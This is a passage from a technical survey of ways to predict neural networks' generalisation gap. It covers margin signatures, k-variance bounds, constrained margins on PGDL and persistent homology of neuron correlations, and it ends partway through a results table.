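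Nobody can compute the exact distance to the boundary of a deep network efficiently, because the boundary bends. Jiang and colleagues use an approximation that Elsayed and co-workers had proposed. Let $x^l$ be an example's activations at layer $l$, $f_i$ the score (or logit) of its true class, and $f_j$ the highest other score. For small movements in activation space, the difference $f_i - f_j$ changes almost linearly, and it falls fastest in the direction opposite to its gradient. Dividing the difference by the rate at which it falls gives the distance at which the scores would be equal:

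$$d(x^l) = \frac{f_i(x^l) - f_j(x^l)}{\|\nabla_{x^l} f_i(x^l) - \nabla_{x^l} f_j(x^l)\|_2}$$

In the last hidden layer, the scores are linear functions of the activations, so the formula is exact. For mango B in the small network from the beginning, the scores differ by 0.5 and the gradient of the difference is (1, −3, −1), which has length $\sqrt{11}$. The distance is therefore $0.5/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.15$, as calculated earlier from the plane. In the original square of colour and softness, the formula is not always exact. For mango A it gives 0.15, but the true distance is 0.158 because the boundary has a corner nearby. Deep networks have many more corners, so the error can be larger.

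A distance at a hidden layer depends on the layer's arbitrary scale, so Jiang and colleagues divide it by the spread of the activations. They compute each neuron's variance over the training examples and add these variances to get the total variation $\nu$. The spread is $\sqrt{\nu}$. For example, a layer of two neurons with variances 9 and 16 has a total variation of 25 and a spread of 5. The table shows one training example in a layer with this spread, before and after we multiply all the layer's activations by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10.

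| | Original layer | Layer stretched tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient norm | 4 | 0.4 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.5 | 5 |
| Spread of the activations | 5 | 50 |
| Normalised margin | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the stretched layer, moving one unit changes the logits by only a tenth as much as before, so the gradient shrinks and the distance to the decision boundary grows. The spread of the activations grows by the same factor, so the normalised margin stays at 0.1.

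### Twenty numbers per network

A network trained on 50,000 images has 50,000 margins at every layer. Jiang and colleagues reduce each distribution to the five numbers that define a box plot: the median, the first and third quartiles, and two "fences" that mark the ends of the distribution, excluding outliers. They do this at four evenly spaced places, the input and three hidden layers, so the margin signature has 20 numbers however deep the network is. The signature leaves out misclassified training examples, which would have negative margins.

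The predicted gap is a weighted sum of the logarithms of these numbers $\theta_k$:

$$\hat g = b + \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_k \ln \theta_k$$

Linear regression finds the coefficients $a_k$ and $b$ that best fit a pool of networks with known gaps. Because the model uses the logarithms of the margins, doubling the median margin at a given layer changes the predicted gap by the same number of points, whether the median was small or large.

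The gap predicted by the fitted formula evidently depends heavily on the shape of each layer's margin distribution as well as on the size of the margins. The coefficients published for the first pool, which appear to belong to the logarithmic fit, include −1.60 for the median at the input and +2.41 for the third quartile there. The five coefficients for each layer sum to nearly zero (−0.02 at the input and 0.05, −0.07 and −0.04 at the hidden layers), so doubling every margin in the network would lower the predicted gap by only about 6 points. Raising only the third quartile at the input by 10% would increase the predicted gap by 23 points, although such an isolated change is unlikely because quartiles usually move together.

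### How well the signature predicts

Jiang and colleagues trained three pools of networks:

- **216 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.** All have nine layers. They differ in width, batch normalisation, dropout, weight decay and whether the training images were altered. Their gaps range from 1 to 35 points.
- **216 ResNets on CIFAR-10.** All have 32 layers. They differ in width, type of normalisation, learning rate, weight decay and alteration of the images. Their gaps range from 6 to 13.5 points.
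- **324 ResNets on CIFAR-100.** The settings are the same with one more learning rate, and the gaps range from 1 to 75 points.

They released these networks, with their code, as a dataset called DEMOGEN. To test the signature, they split each pool at random into ten parts, fitted the formula to nine of them and predicted the gaps for the networks in the tenth. The table gives the average $R^2$ on the held-out parts, for the full method and for versions with some components removed.

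| Version | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full signature | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| No normalisation | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| No logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Best four of the 20 numbers | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Input only | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| First hidden layer only | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Second hidden layer only | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
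| Third hidden layer only | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Output margins, spectral normalisation | 0.70 | – | – |

With an $R^2$ of 0.90, the typical prediction error is still about 32% of the standard deviation of the generalisation gaps in the pool. If that standard deviation were 8 percentage points, the typical error would be 2.5 points, more than twice the standard error from testing an 85% accurate network on 1,000 new images.

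The signature predicts generalisation better than output margins normalised by the method of Bartlett and colleagues. On the first pool, its adjusted $R^2$, which measures the fit to the whole pool and penalises extra variables, is 0.94, against 0.73 for output margins. Part of the advantage comes from using 20 numbers instead of five, but the five numbers from the third hidden layer alone reach an $R^2$ of 0.84 on held-out networks. Jiang and colleagues could not make this comparison for ResNets because it was unclear how to apply the spectral bound to connections that skip layers.

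They conclude that margins from a single layer are not enough. This is clearly true for the ResNets on CIFAR-10, where no single layer scores above 0.33 and all four together reach 0.81. But on CIFAR-100, the first hidden layer does almost as well as the full signature. The most useful layer also differs between pools, so someone with a new kind of network wouldn't know in advance which layer to measure.

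Leaving out normalisation lowers the regression's score surprisingly little, by between 0.02 and 0.07. Stretching a layer tenfold multiplies all five of its statistics by 10 but leaves the ratios between them unchanged, and a sum of logarithms can express such ratios. The regression can therefore learn to ignore much of the scale, which is consistent with the coefficients nearly cancelling. Scale still matters for a summary consisting of one raw distance, because there is no second statistic to form a ratio with.

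### Near-copies and other weaknesses of the test

The random splits make the test easier than it looks. Jiang and colleagues trained each configuration in the first pool twice and each configuration in the ResNet pools three times. The pools contain only 108, 72 and 108 distinct configurations. When the split is random, a held-out network from the first pool has about a 90% chance that its twin is among the networks used for fitting. For the ResNets, the chance that at least one of the two other copies is there is about 99%. (The first pool may be a partial exception. Some of its networks had 20% of their labels corrupted, and the listed settings don't show which, so some twins may have had different labels.)

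It is hard to say how much this inflates the results. A formula with 21 coefficients can't memorise the gap of every configuration, so the copies help it less than they would help a more flexible predictor. But the test still mostly measures how well the formula works on configurations it was fitted to. DEMOGEN is public, so it would be easy to run a stricter test that keeps all copies of a configuration on the same side of the split, or holds out, for example, every network with the highest weight decay.

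The study also does not compare its predictions with ones based on the training settings. If two runs of the same configuration have similar gaps, one could predict a held-out network's gap from other runs of its configuration without measuring any activations. Depth cannot explain the results within a pool, since it is constant there, but weight decay, width or altered images could. A score such as CMI, which Jiang and other colleagues adopted later, directly tests whether a measure is informative about the gap beyond what the training settings already reveal.

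Training accuracy is a simpler candidate predictor of the gap. To get some small gaps, Jiang and colleagues used weight decay strong enough to lower the training accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 pool, no network has a test accuracy above 73%, so a network with a gap of 1 point can't have classified more than 74% of its training images correctly. For such networks, poor training accuracy alone suggests a small gap. The signature does worst on the ResNets for CIFAR-10, which all have a test accuracy of at least 83% and so can't differ much in training accuracy. Their gaps also cover a much narrower range, which Jiang and colleagues suspect explains the weaker fit. Either way, the values of 0.90 and 0.96 probably overstate how well margins predict the gap for networks that all fit their training data, as those in PGDL do.

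Jiang and colleagues also fitted one formula to several pools at once. The held-out $R^2$ was 0.88 for both architectures on CIFAR-10, 0.95 for ResNets on both datasets and 0.93 for all three pools together. The fitting data included every architecture and dataset, so these results don't show that a formula fitted to one pool would work on another. $R^2$ also tends to rise when pools with different average gaps are combined, because predicting the differences between those averages explains some of the variance.

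Fitting the formula requires networks whose generalisation gaps are already known, so its practical value depends heavily on whether it transfers between tasks. Someone with too little data to set any aside for testing can't fit the 21 coefficients, and would have to reuse coefficients fitted on another task. The method is more useful to someone who has already tested a hundred networks and wants quick estimates for many more of the same kind.

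### Margins and the cost of moving a cloud

Dividing by the square root of total variation works reasonably well, but the choice had no theory behind it. Total variation also has the odd property of increasing when the classes move further apart, because it measures the spread of all examples together. Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, proposed dividing by the spread within each class, measured in a way that leads to a generalisation bound.

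Optimal transport is the theory of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. For two samples of $k$ points each, one matches every point in the first with a point in the second so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. This smallest average is the Wasserstein distance $W_1$. On a line, the cheapest way to match the sample {0, 4} with {1, 3} is 0 with 1 and 4 with 3, so $W_1 = 1$. The $k$-variance of a distribution is the average of $W_1$ over pairs of independent samples $S$ and $\tilde S$ of size $k$:

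$$\mathrm{Var}_k = \mathbb{E}\big[W_1(S, \tilde S)\big]$$

Unlike ordinary variance, the $k$-variance is small for a class that consists of several tight clumps. Suppose half of a class lies at one point and half at another, 10 units away. With $k = 1$, the two samples are one point each, and the average distance between them is 5. With $k = 100$, each sample has roughly 50 points in each clump, so only about 6 points need to move to make the samples match, and the $k$-variance is about 0.56. Without such clumps, the $k$-variance can fall much more slowly, at a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension of the activations. If they lie close to a set of dimension $d$, with $d$ above 2, Chuang and colleagues show that the $k$-variance shrinks at least as fast as $k^{-1/d}$, up to a constant. A hundredfold increase in $k$ reduces this bound by a factor of 3.2 in four dimensions but only 1.6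 in ten.

The link to generalisation is that the training set is one sample and future examples are another. If moving the training activations onto the new ones requires only short distances, a classifier whose scores change slowly in activation space can't treat the two samples very differently. Chuang and colleagues turn this into a bound. For activations at a fixed layer, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

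$$\text{error} \le \hat R_\gamma + \sum_c p_c \, \frac{\mathrm{Lip}_c}{\gamma} \, \mathrm{Var}_{m_c} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

$\hat R_\gamma$ is again the share of training examples with an output margin of $\gamma$ or less, and $m$ is the total number of training examples. For each class $c$, $p_c$ is the class's share of all examples, $m_c$ is its number of training examples, and $\mathrm{Var}_{m_c}$ is the $k$-variance of its activations with $k = m_c$. The Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}_c$ is the most that the output margin for class $c$ can change per unit of distance in activation space.

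If this rate is 2, the $k$-variance is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 4 for every class, the middle term is 0.25. Stretching the layer tenfold reduces the rate to 0.2 and raises the $k$-variance to 5, so the term stays the same.

The bound also connects margins with the cluster measures of the previous section. Chuang and colleagues prove that classes must be far apart if the margins are large and the scores change slowly. By the same reasoning, if every example has an output margin of at least $\gamma$, then $\mathrm{Lip}_c/\gamma$ is at least $2/D$, where $D$ is the Wasserstein distance from class $c$ to the nearest other class. Before weighting by $p_c$, the class then contributes at least $2\,\mathrm{Var}_{m_c}/D$, a ratio of spread to separation much like the Davies-Bouldin index. So if the $k$-variance of every class is more than half the distance from that class to the nearest other class, the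 bound on the error exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

The spectral complexity in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues depends only on the weights, whereas this bound depends on where the activations of each class lie, so it can reflect corrupted labels. Chuang and colleagues trained two Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 to 100% training accuracy, one with true labels (12.9% test error) and one with random labels (89.7%). Output margins and unnormalised distances hardly distinguished the two networks, but both kinds of margin distinguished them after division by the $k$-variance term. This is an easy case with only two networks.

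The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory, partly because the theorem assumes that the layers producing the activations are fixed before the examples are drawn. Those layers are actually trained on the same examples, and they may place the training points of a class closer together than new points from that class. The $k$-variance of the training activations would then be smaller than that of new examples.

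Computing $\mathrm{Lip}_c$ exactly is also intractable for ReLU networks. Chuang and colleagues estimate it with the largest gradient they find at the training examples. This can only underestimate $\mathrm{Lip}_c$, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. They acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work. When they instead used the product of spectral norms, which is an upper bound on $\mathrm{Lip}_c$, the predictions became much worse. With first-layer activations on Task 2 of PGDL, the CMI fell from 26.78 to 1.19.

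The third problem affects the version that replaces the output margin with the distance formula of Jiang and colleagues. Chuang and colleagues set the formula's Lipschitz constant to 1 because its gradient, wherever it exists, has a length of almost exactly 1. But the estimated distance can jump where a neuron switches on or off. At mango B's place in the square of colour and softness, the estimate is 0.25 on the side where colour exceeds softness and 0.35 on the other. A quantity that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theorem gives no limit on the error. This version may still be a useful predictor. On PGDL, margins divided by $k$-variance scored higher than the older margins on six of the eight tasks, though often only slightly higher than those divided by total variation.

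## Where margins mislead, and margins confined to the data's main directions

The margin signature predicted generalisation gaps well on its own pools of networks, but it needed 21 fitted coefficients. The average margin is a simpler predictor that needs no fitting, but networks with larger average margins at the input mostly don't generalise better. In hidden layers, whether they do depends on the layer and the task. The average margin predicts generalisation much better when the search for the decision boundary is limited to the directions in which real images vary most.

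### Wrong labels and noise images

In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) corrupted part of a training set in two ways and compared the effects on margins. In one version, they gave some images a random wrong label. In the other, they kept those images' labels but replaced their pixels with random noise of the same mean and spread. Mouton gives the details in his thesis. They corrupted 20% of the training set for MNIST and 10% for CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 100 to 10,000 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 networks were convolutional, with varying numbers of filters. Nearly all the networks fitted their training data perfectly. For each network, they used a numerical optimiser to search for the nearest boundary point to each of 10,000 training images, making almost nine million searches per dataset across all networks.

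In every version, larger networks had larger average input margins and better validation accuracy. Margins therefore predicted generalisation here, but the number of neurons would have too, since network size was the only setting that varied.

Mislabelled examples and noise images both had smaller margins than clean examples in the same network. The wrong labels also greatly reduced the clean examples' margins and the validation accuracy. The noise images left the clean examples' margins almost unchanged in large networks. They hardly affected validation accuracy on MNIST and lowered it somewhat on CIFAR-10.

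Wrong labels reduce margins partly by putting examples with different labels close together. If a network classifies two such examples according to their labels, the line between them must cross the decision boundary, so neither margin can exceed the distance between them. A handwritten 7 labelled "2" lies among other 7s, so it limits their margins as well as its own. But the measured margins are about a tenth of this limit. In the largest networks trained on wrong labels, the limit accounts for only 17% of the variation in margins on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR-10.

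Noise images need another explanation, because they are far from all other examples. On MNIST, each was at least 10 units from the nearest example with a different label, yet its margin was small. Mouton speculates that once a network has memorised such an isolated image, nothing in training pushes the boundary further away from it.

A small average margin can therefore result either from a network that handles real images poorly or from a training set that contains noise images. Suppose the clean images in a training set have an average margin of 2. If we replace a fifth of them with noise images whose average margin is 1, the overall average falls to 1.8, even if the network handles real images as well as before. Average margins are comparable only between networks whose training sets contain a similar mix of examples. Networks within one PGDL task meet this condition because they share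 a training set.

Mouton repeated the measurements in the hidden layers, dividing the margins by the spread of the activations. The order of clean and spoiled examples by margin mostly held, but on MNIST the average normalised margin shrank as the networks became wider and more accurate. Without normalisation, the average margin stayed roughly constant above a certain width. He suspects that normalisation caused the decline. If he is right, normalising hidden margins to protect them against rescaling can produce a false trend when layers differ in width.

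### Ranking the PGDL networks

Mouton first tried the regression of Jiang and colleagues on PGDL, fitting it to two thirds of the networks in each task and testing it on the rest. With five numbers per layer, it overfitted badly on the small tasks. On Task 9, where it fitted 20 numbers to 21 networks, the average $R^2$ was about −2,215. He then kept only the third quartile and the upper fence of each layer's distribution. With these, hidden margins reached an $R^2$ between 0.63 and 0.93 on six tasks, but only 0.38 on Task 7 and 0.30 on Task 8. These values are probably slightly optimistic, because he dropped the other three numbers after seeing the first results on the same networks.

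One can rank networks by their average margin without fitting a formula. The table shows Kendall's $\tau$ between the average margin and test accuracy, so a good predictor has a positive value. All distances come from the first-order formula in the previous section, and hidden margins are normalised.

| Task | Input | First hidden layer | Last hidden layer | Average of all hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
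| 1 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 6 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 8 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Input margins have no correlation with generalisation on Task 1 and a slightly negative one on Tasks 6 and 8. On Task 2 their $\tau$ is 0.68, nearly the same as the first hidden layer's, but their CMI is only 6.09, against 37.14 for that layer. Much of their success on Task 2 comes from ranking networks that differ in depth or dropout. They rank networks almost perfectly when only depth (1.00) or only dropout (0.93) varies, but do little better than chance when only weight decay varies (0.11) and slightly worse than chance when only batch size varies (−0.15).

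How well hidden margins predict generalisation depends heavily on the layer. The last layer is the best choice on Task 1 and nearly useless on Tasks 4 and 5. Mouton calls hidden margins brittle because nobody can know in advance which layer will suit a given task. That is true of individual tasks, but the first layer has the highest average on both the four development tasks and the four final ones. Choosing the layer with the highest average on the development tasks would therefore have given the highest average on the final tasks too.

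Margins also don't fail consistently for any particular training setting. When only weight decay varies, for example, first-layer margins rank networks very well on Tasks 2, 6 and 9 ($\tau$ of 0.93 or more), but poorly on Tasks 1, 4, 7 and 8 (0.29 or less).

### Does a more exact distance help?

The first-order formula only estimates the distance to the boundary, so measurement error might explain these failures. To check, Mouton adapted DeepFool, a method for finding the smallest change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. His version works as follows:

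1. Use the first-order formula to estimate the distance to each rival class, and pick the nearest.
2. Move towards that boundary by a fixed fraction of the estimated distance.
3. Return any pixel that has left its permitted range to the edge of that range.
4. Repeat from the new point until the total distance from the original image stops changing. If the point has crossed the boundary, the next step moves it back.

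With fractions below 1, this method found closer boundary points than the optimiser from the noise experiments, with far less computation. It also showed that the first-order formula is accurate only for small margins. For larger margins, the formula gives values that are too high or too low, depending on the network and task.

The more accurate distances did not lead to better predictions. Average $\tau$ for input margins was 0.24 with the formula, 0.26 with full DeepFool steps and 0.19 with quarter steps, which find the closest points. For the first hidden layer, the values were 0.51, 0.53 and 0.52. The DeepFool measurements took about two weeks in total on one graphics processor.

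An earlier paper, *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023), reported an even lower average of 0.09 for input margins with DeepFool. Nearly all of the difference comes from Tasks 4 and 5. Pixel values in these tasks cover a smaller range, and the thesis uses a ten times finer stopping rule for them, so the paper's searches probably stopped too early. Either way, measurement error does not explain why input margins fail.

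### Searching only where images vary

A more likely explanation is that the nearest boundary point lies in an irrelevant direction. For example, MNIST digits always have black borders. A network may have a small margin because its answer changes when a few border pixels turn grey, but this weakness won't affect its accuracy on real digits. Mouton and colleagues therefore measure the distance to the boundary only along directions in which the training images vary a lot, and call this a constrained margin.

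They find these directions with principal component analysis. The first principal component of a dataset is the direction in which its points vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the principal components of the training images. They are the same for every network trained on those images.
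2. Plot the variance along each component in decreasing order, on a logarithmic scale, and keep the components before the curve's bend, or "elbow". An existing algorithm called Kneedle locates the bend.
3. For each of 5,000 correctly classified training images (or all available ones, if there are fewer), search for the boundary with the modified DeepFool method, moving only along combinations of the chosen components.
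4. Average the distances.

In the third step, every point $\hat x$ that the search can reach from an image $x$ has the form

$$\hat x = x + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \beta_k p_k,$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are the chosen components and the search adjusts the numbers $\beta_k$. The first-order estimate changes in only one place, because it now ignores the part of the gradient that points in other directions:

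$$d(x) = \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\big\| P\,(\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)) \big\|_2}$$

The scores $f_i$ and $f_j$ are as before, and the rows of the matrix $P$ are the chosen components, each with length 1.

Among the mango network's four training mangoes, browner ones are also softer, so the first component points along (0.66, 0.75) in colour and softness and accounts for 98% of the variance. For mango A, the scores differ by 0.3, and the gradient of this difference has length 2 and points along the softness axis. The ordinary margin estimate is therefore 0.3/2 = 0.15, which corresponds to the mango getting softer without getting browner. Along the first component, the difference changes by 2 × 0.75 ≈ 1.5 per unit, so the constrained margin is about 0.20.

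The restriction is far more severe with images. The elbow method kept between three and eight components, although a small colour photograph has 3,072 coordinates. Mouton also examined which directions the ordinary search uses, with three networks from each of four tasks. The leading components, which account for 70% of the variance in the images, made up about 1% or less of the movement to the nearest boundary point. The trailing components, which account for the last 1% of the variance, generally made up 40 to 80% of the movement.

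Boundary points found by an ordinary search are indistinguishable by eye from the original image. In a constrained search, the changes are visible: parts of a photograph turn black or change colour, and one pair of trousers from Fashion-MNIST gains the faint outline of a shoe before the network classifies it as an ankle boot.

### How constrained margins score

The next table compares CMI scores. The first three columns use the modified DeepFool search. The fourth shows another measure by Natekar and Sharma, hidden margins computed on mixtures of training examples. The last shows the best combination of scores from Schiff and colleagues.

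| Task | Constrained margin | Input margin | First hidden layer | Hidden margins on mixtures | Response curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.49 | 1.76 | 9.60 | 1.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 50.63 | 6.34 | 36.07 | 47.33 | 38.08 |
| 4 | 21.41 | 17.40 | 34.35 | 43.22 | 33.76 |
| 5 | 4.80 | 13.16 | 17.32 | 34.57 | 20.33 |
| 6 | 30.73 | 2.14 | 5.25 | 11.46 | 40.06 |
| 7 | 13.20 | 2.51 | 3.14 | 21.98 | 13.19 |
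| 8 | 13.35 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 1.48 | 10.30 |
| 9 | 51.46 | 1.67 | 27.27 | 20.78 | 33.16 |
| Average, Tasks 6–9 | 27.19 | 1.73 | 8.98 | 13.93 | 24.18 |

Kendall's $\tau$ for constrained margins averages 0.66 over all eight tasks, compared with 0.19 for input margins and 0.53 for margins at the first hidden layer. It is positive on every task and is 0.60 on Task 8. The ranking of the Task 8 networks by test accuracy is therefore not just noise, even though their accuracies are within about 3 points of each other.

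A more exact search does help constrained margins. Their average CMI is 28.13 with DeepFool but only 17.58 with the first-order formula, which is hardly better than the 16.80 for the first hidden layer. This makes sense, because the boundary is further away along the leading components, and the formula is least reliable over long distances.

Mouton and colleagues report that they designed the method using only the development tasks and tuned nothing on Tasks 6 to 9, so their average on the final tasks is more trustworthy than most scores published after the competition. Measuring one network takes a minute or two. The method avoids the rescaling problem without normalisation because all networks in a task receive the same images, and nobody can stretch the input space of one network alone.

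But the lead over response curves depends on Task 9. Without it, constrained margins would average 19.09 on the remaining final tasks and response curves 21.18. Mouton also leaves the GAN method out of his comparison. On the six tasks where that method has scores, it averages 44.6 and constrained margins average 30.2.

When only one training setting varies at a time, constrained margins have an average $\tau$ of 0.60, against 0.46 for first-hidden-layer margins and 0.21 for input margins. The average for constrained margins is above 0.5 whether the setting varied is learning rate, batch size, weight decay, dropout, depth or width. Depth alone therefore does not explain these results, and constrained margins carry some information of their own, at least for small convolutional networks.

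### How many components, and when the method fails

The theory doesn't specify how many components to use. On Tasks 1, 2 and 4, the elbow method chose a number close to the best one. Adding more components made the predictions worse, until they were no better than those of ordinary input margins, which use every direction. Using ten lower-ranked components instead also made them worse, and on Task 1 the correlation became negative.

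On Task 5, the correlation rises as components are added and peaks at 0.40 with 270, while the other development tasks do best with two to five. Even at its peak, the constrained margin does worse than first-layer margins on this task. Task 5's networks differ from Task 4's mainly in lacking batch normalisation, and Mouton doesn't know why this should matter so much. This failure is worrying because a user with a new kind of network could not tell beforehand whether it would behave like Task 4 or Task 5.

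Depth also affects how constrained margin relates to test accuracy, a problem that $\tau$ partly hides. In Task 1, the relationship is clear among networks with two convolutional layers and among networks with six, but it differs between the two groups, so the same margin can correspond to different accuracies at different depths. A weaker version of this pattern appears in Tasks 2, 4, 6 and 9.

The method also assumes that the highest-variance directions are the ones that matter for classification, and Mouton constructs a case where this is false. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and all other coordinates are noise with a standard deviation of 10. A plane through the origin separates the classes perfectly, with an ordinary margin of 1. But the leading components point along the noise, almost parallel to the plane, so the constrained margin is huge and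 uninformative. The results on PGDL suggest that small photographs rarely have this structure. Other kinds of data might, and Mouton tested only image classifiers with 2 to 12 layers.

### Does enlarging margins improve generalisation?

A measure can predict generalisation without being a good target for training. Breiman's arc-gv is a classic example: it maximises the smallest margin but generalised worse than AdaBoost. Reyzin and Schapire reproduced this result in 2006 and found that arc-gv had built more complex trees than AdaBoost. This fits the margin bound for voting methods, in which a richer set of simple classifiers can cancel the benefit of larger margins. Reyzin and Schapire still consider larger margins desirable, but not if achieving them makes the classifiers too complex.

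In 2018, Elsayed and co-workers trained neural networks for larger margins by adding a penalty to the loss for every training example closer to the boundary than a chosen distance. They measured distances at the input, in hidden layers and at the output. According to Mouton, average margins grew and the networks became more resistant to adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a network). The networks also generalised better when some training labels were wrong, but test accuracy did not improve significantly when the labels were correct. The distances were unnormalised, so training could have reduced the penalty in the hidden layers partly by scaling up the activations.

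Training on adversarial examples also pushes the boundary away from the data, but Mouton cites work by Tsipras and co-workers in which it consistently lowered accuracy on ordinary test images. Results conflict for networks trained in the usual way. Among 18 ImageNet classifiers, the more accurate ones were easier to fool, while a study of eight other networks found the opposite.

Ordinary input margins barely predict generalisation, so it is unsurprising that enlarging them achieves little. Constrained margins are a more promising target, and Mouton suggests using them as a training penalty, but he did not train any networks this way. Their correlation with test accuracy was measured in networks trained without such a penalty, and it might weaken or disappear if networks were trained directly for large constrained margins.

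## Persistent homology of correlations between neurons

Convex hulls, clusters and margins describe where the training examples lie, usually in one layer at a time. Another group of methods uses the neuron point cloud, which can include the whole network. These methods measure which neurons' activations rise and fall together as the training images pass through the network, and describe the pattern with persistent homology. They ignore the labels and the decision boundary.

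If the activations of neurons $i$ and $j$ have correlation $r_{ij}$ over the training images, the distance between the two neurons is

$$d_{ij} = 1 - |r_{ij}|.$$

Two neurons are at distance 0 if their activations are perfectly correlated, whether positively or negatively, and at distance 1 if they are uncorrelated. Ignoring the sign of the correlation makes sense because the next layer can cancel a difference in sign by flipping the sign of a weight. In the mango network, the correlations between the three hidden neurons are 0.84, −0.44 and −0.52, so the distances are 0.16, 0.56 and 0.48. The neurons and all the distances between them form the functional graph. Rescaling a neuron's activations does not change these distances, so they need no normalisation.

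### Four neurons in a ring

Persistent homology connects every pair of points whose distance is at most some threshold, and records how the shape changes as the threshold rises from 0. Suppose four neurons form a ring. Each has a correlation of 0.6 with its two neighbours and 0.3 with the neuron across from it. Subtracting each correlation from 1 gives distances of 0.4 and 0.7.

At each threshold, one builds a shape called the Vietoris-Rips complex. It contains every point, a line between any two points within the threshold of each other, and a filled triangle for any three points that are all within the threshold of one another. (Larger groups add solid pieces, which matter only for holes of higher dimension.)

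| Threshold | Lines | Connected pieces | Open loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | none | 4 | 0 |
| from 0.4 to just below 0.7 | the 4 sides of the ring | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 and above | all 6 pairs | 1 | 0 |

Homology in dimension 0, written $H_0$, describes the connected pieces. Each neuron starts as its own piece at threshold 0, and whenever two pieces merge, one of them dies. Here three pieces die at 0.4 and the last one never dies.

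The loops belong to $H_1$, homology in dimension 1. A loop is born when lines close it and dies when triangles fill it. At 0.7, the two diagonals appear. Triangle 1-2-3 then has sides 12, 23 and 13, and triangle 1-3-4 has sides 13, 34 and 14. Together the triangles fill the loop, because the shared side 13 cancels and leaves only the four sides of the ring. Software does the same calculation with a large matrix of zeros and ones.

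The persistence diagram for dimension 1 contains a single point, (0.4, 0.7). The loop's lifetime, its death minus its birth, is 0.3, and its midlife, the average of the two, is 0.55. A long lifetime means that neighbouring neurons on the loop are much more strongly correlated than neurons on opposite sides. Three neurons cannot form an open loop, because a triangle fills as soon as its third side appears, so the mango network has no loops. It has two deaths in dimension 0, at 0.16 and 0.48.

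This distance can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If neuron A has a correlation of 0.8 with B, B has 0.8 with C, and A has 0.3 with C, the direct distance from A to C is 0.7 but the detour through B is 0.4. Persistent homology still works, but Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, point out that $\sqrt{1 - r_{ij}^2}$ does obey the rule and connects the neurons in the same order. The thresholds change, however. With the new distance, the loop in the ring is born at 0.80 and dies at about 0.95, so its lifetime is 0.15 instead of 0.3. A summary that averages births or deaths therefore depends on the choice of distance as well as on the network.

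### Why loops are expensive

Deaths in dimension 0 take little computation. An algorithm sorts the pairs of neurons by distance, goes through the list, and records each distance at which two separate pieces merge. Finding loops also requires the triangles, and 3,000 neurons form about 4.5 million pairs and 4.5 billion possible triangles.

In the worst case, the standard algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of triangles, and the number of triangles grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the number of neurons could multiply the running time by $2^9 = 512$. Good software avoids most of this work, but Ballester and colleagues still put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Corneanu and colleagues stay within this limit by treating each convolutional filter as one node. Computing the topology of VGG-16, one of their largest networks, this way took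 5 minutes and 15 seconds on a single processor.

### A formula with three coefficients

Corneanu and co-workers first applied this approach to small networks in *What Does It Mean to Learn in Deep Networks?* (2019). They connected neurons whose correlation exceeded a threshold and counted the holes at each threshold. For the ring, the count is 1 for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7 and 0 otherwise. They used curves of this count against the threshold to decide when to stop training and to detect adversarial examples.

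In 2020, they moved on to predicting the size of the generalisation gap. They reduce a network's $C$ loops, with births $b_i$ and deaths $d_i$, to an average lifetime $\lambda$ ("life") and an average midlife $\mu$, and predict the gap with a linear formula:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} (d_i - b_i), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{b_i + d_i}{2}, \qquad \hat g = c_1\lambda + c_2\mu + c_3$$

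Subtracting the predicted gap from the training performance gives an estimate of test performance. They tested the formula on three kinds of problem:

- **Object recognition**, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a part of ImageNet with 200 classes. The networks were AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and three custom networks with two, four and six convolutional layers.
- **Facial action units**, which are small movements of facial muscles, with three datasets. Here the measure of performance was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.
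- **Semantic segmentation**, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, with street scenes and a standard set of photographs. Performance was the overlap between predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area.

To get a range of gaps, they used three learning rates and trained on 100%, 50% or 30% of the data. They fitted a separate formula for each architecture. The table shows the average absolute error, in percentage points, when they left one sample out of the fit and predicted its gap.

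| Problem | Life only | Midlife only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 11.86 | 9.89 | 8.45 |
| Facial action units | 6.62 | 4.90 | 5.52 |
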